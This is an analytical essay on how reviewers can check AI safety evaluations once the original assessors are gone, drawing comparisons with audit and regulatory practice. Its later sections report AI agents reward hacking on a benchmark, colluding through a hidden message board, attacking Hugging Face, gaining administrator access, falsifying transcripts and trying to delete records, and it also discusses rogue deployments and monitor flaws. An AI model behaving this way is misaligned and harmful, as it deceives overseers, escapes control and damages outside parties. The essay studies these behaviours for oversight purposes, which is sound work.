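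Companies that could not get a signed report from Andersen, or did not want one, could file unaudited accounts by the normal deadline and generally had 60 more days to file accounts audited by another firm. For a financial year ending in December 2001, the two deadlines were 1 April and 31 May. Companies had to state prominently on the cover of the first filing that the accounts were unaudited and why. The SEC did not extend this option to companies that were not yet filing regular public reports, such as those selling shares to the public for the first time.

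For earlier years, a company that had made reasonable efforts to get a reissued report from Andersen, without success, could file a copy of Andersen's last signed report. It had to mark the copy clearly as previously issued and not reissued by Andersen.

Another of the rules removed some of investors' legal protection. A company selling new securities normally needs its auditor's written consent to include the audit report in the offering documents. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an auditor who consents can be liable to investors if the audited figures are materially wrong. According to Journal of Accountancy, investors can recover under that Act for ordinary negligence, whereas outsiders suing under common law generally have to show gross negligence or fraud. The SEC waived the consent requirement if a company could not get consent after reasonable efforts and disclosed how the lack of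 consent limited investors' ability to recover money. The company's own liability for its filings did not change.

The SEC thus let investors keep using the information while telling them that its author no longer stood behind it. That seems a reasonable compromise when nobody has shown the report to be wrong. It would be less reasonable if the accounts had changed, and the rules for new auditors are stricter in that case.

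PCAOB's *AI 23*, a set of auditing interpretations unrelated to artificial intelligence, covers cases where a company's previous auditor has closed. If the earlier year's accounts are unchanged, the new auditor does not have to audit them again. It states that other auditors examined them, gives the date and type of their report, and ordinarily adds that those auditors have closed.

If the company has restated the old accounts, the successor auditor can sometimes audit just the changes. It may then say that it gives no opinion on the old accounts as a whole. But a full re-audit is usually necessary in cases such as when the company corrected an error, changed net income, or reported that it had discontinued part of its business. An error is especially worrying because there may be other undiscovered ones.

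A company can sometimes avoid a re-audit if its previous auditor still exists. PCAOB staff advised in 2006 that a new auditor is more likely to be able to check only the changes if it can read the previous auditor's working papers and get answers to its questions. The same is true when the company has only applied a new accounting method to old figures. But if the previous auditor has closed, significant changes of that kind ordinarily call for a re-audit. Losing the author therefore seems to matter little while nobody challenges a report, but much more once somebody has to revise it.

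*Audit Redux* reported that many companies that had changed auditors over the previous year had chosen re-audits without being forced to. Their managers wanted to show that they had taken proper care and to reassure shareholders who doubted the original audits.

### Old data for a nuclear waste repository

Andersen's successors could at least expect a file that followed professional standards, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider data that might have no such file.

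Highly radioactive waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, so anyone who wants to bury it must show that the surrounding rock will contain it. Universities, oil companies and government laboratories made some of the relevant measurements before the repository programme's quality rules applied, or outside those rules. In 1988, the NRC published NUREG-1298, *Qualification of Existing Data for High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, which sets out four ways to decide whether such data are fit to use. An applicant may combine them.

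To see how each route works, suppose an oil company drilled a well near the proposed site in 1975 and measured how easily water passes through the rock. Everyone who took part has since retired.

**Equivalent quality assurance.** The reviewer compares the oil company's practices with the repository's requirements. She looks for written procedures, instrument calibration records, and evidence that the staff were properly trained. If the old controls were as good as the modern ones, she can accept the measurements even though nobody was following the modern rules. This method depends heavily on surviving records.

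**Corroborating data.** She looks for other data on the same property. For example, a university team may have pumped water from a nearby well in 1982 and calculated a similar value from how fast the water level fell. The agreement is persuasive because the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. If the university had reused the oil company's samples and instruments, a shared fault could have caused the same error in both results.

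**Confirmatory testing.** She commissions new measurements of the same rock under the full quality rules. If new tests on well-chosen samples agree with the 1975 values, she has reason to trust the rest of the old measurements without repeating them all. This works only if the rock is still accessible and its properties haven't changed much.

In a **peer review**, experts who took no part in the original work examine its methods, assumptions and conclusions. They might decide that the measurements are sound for shallow rock but that the oil company was wrong to extend them to greater depths. Experts can judge a method from a good description of it, but they have more trouble detecting a wrongly recorded reading.

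None of these routes requires the original scientists. Together, they also give a reviewer more options than AS 1215 does when the records are poor.

The NRC also lists factors to consider when judging old data, including how good the documentation is, whether anyone independently audited the process that produced the data, how people have used and checked the data before, and whether anyone has replicated the results. Reviewers can still give some credit to work that only partly met the quality rules. Another factor is how important the data are to showing that the repository will perform as required. A reviewer might reasonably accept a thinly documented measurement if it has little effect on the safety case, but demand new tests if the whole case depends on it.

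### When the records are false

The NRC's approach works best if the old records are incomplete but were kept honestly. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with records it could not trust.

Cetero Research was a contract laboratory that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, and much of its work supported applications to sell generic drugs. In a typical study, volunteers take the generic and the original drug at different times, and a laboratory measures how much of each reaches their blood. Similar levels suggest the generic will work the same way.

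FDA inspections in 2010 and Cetero's own investigation found serious problems at the company's Houston laboratory. The problems included records that named technicians as having prepared blood samples when they were not in the laboratory. In July 2011, the FDA told drug companies that they might have to repeat or confirm studies for which the laboratory had analysed samples between April 2005 and June 2010. A company could confirm a result by having the original samples reanalysed, if they were still in good condition.

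Once the FDA had found false entries throughout the laboratory's work, it could no longer use the paperwork to separate the good studies from the bad, so it did not need to show that each result was wrong. Reading the files more carefully would not have solved this, and the technicians' assurances would have helped little. The remaining options were to retest the blood samples or repeat the studies with new volunteers.

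Cetero also shows a weakness in the experienced-auditor test. A file can be complete and easy for a stranger to follow and still describe work that nobody did. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the file, such as a bank's letter, a new count or a second measurement.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accountants can write for an "experienced auditor" because auditors share training and rules. An auditor who reads that a colleague confirmed a sample of customer debts knows roughly what the colleague did and what would count as doing it badly. AI assessors have much less in common. One may think that 100 actions per attempt are enough to test a model fairly, while another thinks anything below 1,000 makes a poor test. With a clear file, each could understand what the other had done, but they would still have no agreed way to decide whose score to believe.

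The lack of shared rules also makes the NRC's first route difficult to follow, because a reviewer cannot easily show that an old evaluation had equivalent quality assurance without an accepted programme to compare it with. Corroboration is often missing too. Reuel and colleagues found that, for nearly all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

Auditors also benefit because many outsiders hold part of the evidence. A bank can confirm how much money a company had on 31 December, and customers can confirm what they owed. In an AI evaluation, the developer may hold the model, the logs and the record of what changed between versions. If the developer's records are wrong, an outside reviewer may have nothing to compare them with.

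Another difference is that a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, whereas rock changes slowly and a bank balance on a past date never changes. The re-auditor in the warehouse could work back from 900 units to 800 because each delivery and sale adds or subtracts a known amount. Even with a full list of the changes to a model, no similar calculation turns the new model's score into the score its predecessor would have got.

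But in some ways AI assessors could do better than accountants. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and the software used to test it, and an assessor can save every action the model took, whereas nobody can preserve a warehouse exactly as it was at year-end, and blood samples degrade even in a freezer. If this material was kept, which depends mostly on somebody deciding to keep it, others could rerun the tests long after the assessor had gone, although individual runs may turn out differently because of random variation.

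## What does an assessor learn by being there?

An assessor who is present during the work can change her tests as she learns more and question the people who built the system. First-hand assessment means testing a system and questioning its developers oneself, rather than reading about it. In 2026, OpenAI and some other developers let outsiders do more of it than before, although the terms limited whom the assessors could question and what they could publish.

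### Following up a result

In the invented network-attack test, the assessor counted three tasks as failures because the model had found the answer in a leftover file. While she still has access to the model, she can delete the file, run the three tasks again, and see whether the model can break in without it. Someone who reads her report a year later can learn at most how she counted the three tasks.

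METR (2026) had a similar difficulty in a real test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Assessors who discover this while testing can study how the model cheated before they decide what to run next. A reader who sees only a final score may not know that the assessors had such a decision to make.

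Staff can tell an assessor about things she would not have thought to ask for. Suppose a developer gives her 5,000 transcripts from its internal tests. They look complete until an engineer mentions that the company's software deletes any run that crashes. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on why outsiders should interview employees: "They help you find your blind spots. They tell you what you're missing."

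An assessor on site may also notice what the developer has not offered. She might see a reference to a monitoring tool, ask for its records, and get a refusal. That refusal is useful to later readers if her contract lets her report it.

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in arguing for it. But it seems right that no test of a finished model can show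 whether the company's monitors cover every place where employees use it.

### How much access assessors get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

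| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending queries and reading the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full internal data and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

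The information might include the training data, the company's own test results, and details of its safeguards. The time allowed before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

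The main argument for giving evaluators wider access is that they can miss dangerous capabilities without it. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its training makes it refuse. An evaluator with only black-box access to the public version may be unable to tell which. She has a better chance if she can use a version without the refusals or read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

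Grey-box access helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with 1% probability on each independent attempt. The chance that ten attempts all miss it is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the answer is short and she can read the model's output probabilities, she can find the 1% directly. With white-box access, she could also train the model a little further to find out whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out.

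Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to also reduce false alarms, because evaluators who understand the set-up and have time to repeat tests are less likely to overstate a danger. They base this on earlier research and discussions with experts. Researchers could test it directly by giving several teams the same model with different levels of access and comparing what they found.

Wider access also creates problems for the developer. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, or may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to a rival. Employees have to spend time supervising the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, and rooms where visitors may read documents but not remove them.

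The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what an evaluator receives. At the lower AALs, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the organisation. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. Their paper recommends it as a starting point for developers of the most capable models and sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on company statements.

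An AAL-4 audit could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible. So even after a good audit today, the company may have misled the auditors about something important. Being on site makes this less likely, but how much less depends on what the assessor can see without the company's help.

### Four developers in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader kind of assessment that METR tried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which an embedded team had tested Anthropic's defences.

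METR concluded in the report that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. Tests of public models alone would have supported this conclusion only weakly, because it depends on what the internal models could do and how closely the companies watched them.

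METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it as a whole. METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements, but it did not last in every case. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

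Any company could also leave the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers could not know whether a fifth company had joined and withdrawn. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies also removed a number of interesting supporting details that it did not flag.

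### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that "never left the premises".

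The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not disclose those redactions independently. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the two organisations had not intended the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

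A developer has a good reason to keep detailed descriptions of security flaws private. But someone who reads only the summary can't retrace how the researchers reached their findings or tell which parts of the system they examined closely.

OpenAI told the researchers' organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. An outside reader therefore has first-hand evidence about the July system but only OpenAI's word for the fixes. A short return visit to repeat the successful attacks would have provided much better evidence about whether the fixes worked.

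### The November 2026 agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed.

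| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
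| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A few models, selected tests, many earlier transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, using OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. The terms thezvi quotes set no length for METR's or Goodfire's work, but they let METR choose its own priorities within the selected training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

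Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group above the company's executives will see them. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

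Some of these terms would help a later reviewer. Transluce will publish which extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A reader of its report should be able to tell whether Transluce looked and found no problem, or could not look.

The restrictions on conversation are more worrying. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reported that if any other employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who knows about deleted runs may not be authorised, and might not want the company to know she had raised the matter. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages,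 which would show them what employees discuss among themselves.

Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to more employees and seek formal statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Even if OpenAI grants every request, none of the four projects is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out.

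By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had described the agreed access as including models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute, but they know about it partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

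### What a team found from published documents

People with almost no inside access can still find serious problems, as a review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) worked mainly from the published case, the company's safety framework and the document describing the model. DeepMind clarified the intent of the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months.

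DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first premise was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second, which tests supported, was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

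The reviewers challenged the first premise by looking for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had privileged access and the ordinary controls failed.

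The Knight Capital example is weaker than the CrowdStrike one, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both cases were accidents, and overseers might be better at catching deliberate sabotage. But sabotage that looked like an honest mistake could pass the same controls, so the CrowdStrike case seems to cast doubt on the premise.

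Barrett and colleagues also checked the evidence behind each step. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They also objected that the case did not explain what would invalidate it, even though DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked.

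But the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, or whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Someone at DeepMind could probably have answered these basic questions in a single meeting.

A desk review can therefore test an argument well if the developer publishes enough of it. The reviewers praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning clearly and releasing its tests, but many reports would give them much less to examine. First-hand access matters more for learning facts that nobody has written down and for checking whether the written ones are true.

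### The costs of presence

An embedded assessor depends on the developer to let her in and, usually, to invite her back. METR was unusually open about how this affected its work on the *Frontier Risk Report*. It said it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim can be good practice, but readers cannot see the omitted claims, so they have to trust METR's judgment about them.

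Refusing payment removes part of this dependence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices. OpenAI also approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, so it still has considerable influence over the work.

Assessors may also come to see problems as the developer does. After months with the same engineers, an assessor may adopt their assumptions about which risks are realistic and stop asking questions the engineers consider settled. It is hard to say how often this happens in AI assessments. The DeepMind review shows why it could matter, because its most important criticism was of an assumption that the company's own authors had built their case on. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies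 and auditors. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Confidentiality can also delay a warning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke one of its own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

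Security rules that make deep access possible can also leave later reviewers with very little to examine. In the summer pilot, the researchers' devices stayed at OpenAI, and most of the evidence on them presumably did too. If both researchers became unavailable, OpenAI would still have the 61-page report, but an outside reviewer would have only the public summary.

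## What can a reviewer establish from the records alone?

If the assessors are unavailable but their records survive, a reviewer can do a desk review, which means examining the report and records without access to the system or the people who tested it. Good records let her check whether the report's claims follow from the evidence. She has to test separately whether the records are complete and genuine, which is harder to establish.

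A desk review can follow seven steps:

1. List the report's claims.
2. Trace each claim to its evidence.
3. Test whether the records are complete.
4. Test whether anyone has altered them.
5. Read a random sample.
6. Look for evidence against the claims.
7. Recompute the figures.

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented for this kind of work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods and mistakes at length as well as their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

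OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 later took part in the attack.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' chains of thought. They worked mostly from records because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and they could not run it. They did not rely on records alone, since they also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data.

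### Claims and their evidence

A report's summary usually mixes several kinds of claim. The figure of 700 agents is a count, so a reviewer needs to know who counted them and by what rule. Wijk and colleagues also interpreted what the models wrote, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal answers. A third claim, that no agent seems to have succeeded in deleting messages from the board, depends on how thorough the search for deletions was.

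The reviewer should also list what the report does not cover, because readers may assume that an unmentioned problem did not occur. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after that date.

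The next step is to find out where each claim came from. The figure of 700 came from an AI model that the investigators had told to go through every transcript and flag anything that was part of the attack or clearly helped it. A reviewer would want to check some of the model's labels by hand.

Other claims rest on OpenAI's word. For example, OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start of the period because a model first gained administrator access to one of its servers that day. Checking this was outside the investigators' scope. Wijk and colleagues mark such claims with phrases like "OpenAI stated", which saves a reviewer a lot of work.

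Public readers cannot see some of the evidence. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. A reader who doubts the investigators' interpretation of a paraphrased passage would need the transcript to check it.

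A reviewer should also check whether the assessors used the results of every test they list. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve classifier searches over the full set of transcripts but say they had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them, so those three add little support to the conclusions.

Even a careful report may not contain all the evidence for its argument. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, it followed up the arguments in the drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. A reviewer who arrives after the authors have left will, at best, find only the written evidence.

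### Are the records complete?

Accurate records can still mislead if they are badly selected. On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find agents that carried out an attack, but it is likely to miss agents that organised the work beforehand, and it gives a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents took part.

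To find out what is missing from the records, a reviewer needs a second list from a different source. For example, an accountant who suspects missing invoices can look for an invoice to match each of the warehouse's delivery notes. Starting from the invoices would not reveal the missing ones.

Wijk and colleagues used the message board as their second list. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the model matched only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six.

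Six out of 15 messages is 40%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The search had missed some authors, so the true share was probably slightly higher. OpenAI put it at roughly 30%, which means the investigators had been working without most of the relevant activity.

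For the third visit, OpenAI assembled a broader set using a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address in the form agents used for their messages. These 1,196 transcripts overlapped with the earlier ones and brought the total to about 1,300.

The investigators traced another 100 random messages. This time the AI model found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, because many had gaps or ended early.

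This test can find gaps only in the coverage of the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. The investigators' searches suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but the investigators could search only the transcripts they had. An agent that took part in the attack without using the main board could be missing from both lists.

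### What changed between the visits

During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators changed their account of the attack considerably as they received more records.

| Visit | Records | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions, because the investigators did not know how complete the data were |
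| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | A better picture of the kinds of message and of how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A chronology of the agents' large projects and of who had organised them |

On their earlier visits, the investigators kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" on the message board and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers, which had taken over from the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments.

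Cotra gave another example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Before the third visit, the team knew that agents sent each other messages such as "hold" and "veto", but not whether these had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". The team had to follow whole projects through the transcripts to see that agents mostly obeyed the messages.

The report might have been published without the broader data. On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for it but offered to proceed with what they had if they could state clearly what might be missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting more data would take substantial time. It supplied the broader data only after the tracing test showed how much was missing.

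If the investigators had published in early August and then become unavailable, a reviewer with the 285 transcripts and the message board could have repeated the tracing test and discovered that most of the activity was missing, but not what the missing transcripts contained. She would also have needed someone at OpenAI to explain how it had selected the 285. The company has since dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

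### Could anyone have altered the records?

A complete set of records may still contain false ones. In most audits, reviewers mainly worry that the developer has removed or changed something. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they could not compare their copies with the originals.

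A further worry in this case is that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues argue that falsifying transcripts without leaving a trace would have been far harder, and that they would have expected to find some partly successful attempts. This seems reasonable, but it depends on AI searches, and the first search for deception had missed even the small tests.

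The message board raised a different problem, because agents could have edited or deleted messages shortly before OpenAI copied them. OpenAI said that it made the copy on 20 July and that, by 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues think tampering unlikely, because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try, but they could not rule it out without transcripts from those last days. A reviewer can check for this problem whenever she knows when the records were copied and who could have changed them before then.

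Having two records of the same event also helps. If an agent deletes a message from the board, the transcript of the agent that wrote it should still show it being written. A reviewer could look for deletions by checking whether each message in the transcripts appears on the board, which is the reverse of the tracing test. The investigators compiled a list of messages from the transcripts, but its roughly 110,000 items included duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post, so an item missing from the board would have been weak evidence of deletion. Tamper-evident records would remove some of these doubts, and METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

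### Reading a random sample

Assessors tend to put striking examples in their reports, so a reviewer should read some records that nobody picked out. If she chooses them at random, she can also calculate how many errors she may have missed.

Suppose an assessor has scored 1,300 transcripts. The reviewer draws 100 at random, scores them again, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 100 correctly scored transcripts is approximately (1 − *p*)^100. She wants to know how high *p* could be before such a clean sample becomes unlikely, so she sets that chance at 5%:

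(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

She can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3%, which could still mean nearly 40 wrongly scored transcripts among the 1,300. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the number of records checked, so she would need about 300 error-free records to lower it to 1%.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on the claim. That rate would make little difference to a finding that a model succeeds in about 30% of its attempts. But if the claim is that a model never tried to sabotage its task, even a few exceptions matter. If the model attempted sabotage in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 would miss every case about 37% of the time.

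The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises an error when she sees one. It also applies only to the records she sampled from, not to any she never received. If the investigators had sampled from their first 285 transcripts and found no errors, they would have learned nothing about the activity missing from those transcripts.

The reviewer may also want to pick out certain records to read, such as the ten runs that the assessor discarded in the invented network-attack test. These can be very informative, but she has to leave them out of the calculation because she did not choose them at random.

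Small samples can still be useful for rough questions. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work, directly or through other agents, from the organiser whose name they had misread. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%, which is enough to show that the organiser had wide influence but not to measure it precisely.

### Looking for contrary evidence

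Before searching, the reviewer should decide what would count against each claim. For instance, a claim that the agents never warned anyone would be wrong if one of them had contacted a person. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating. It returned ten examples, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents had alerted a human.

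Between 40% and 70% of the results were therefore false alarms. These are fairly easy to deal with because someone can read ten passages, but missed cases are harder because nobody knows where to look for them.

A reviewer can estimate how many examples a search misses by planting known ones in the records. Suppose she plants 20 and the search finds 15, or 75%. If it also finds 60 real examples, the records probably contain around 80, because 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. This works only if the planted examples are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and she may have trouble inventing a subtle example of something she has never seen.

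Contrary evidence can also support another explanation for the same events. The agents may have behaved as they did because they were working on hacking tasks, or because many of those tasks were impossible. Cotra favours the second explanation. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had described an agent that also broke out of its test environment and cheated when it faced an impossible biology task. But she accepted that the hacking tasks might have mattered too. More transcripts of the original test would not have settled the question. Someone would have had to run the same model on different impossible tasks, which nobody could do after OpenAI deactivated it.

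### Recomputing the figures

Anyone with a published report can check its arithmetic. Wijk and colleagues sorted the message board's entries into seven groups, and the group counts add up to the stated total of 1,200,597.

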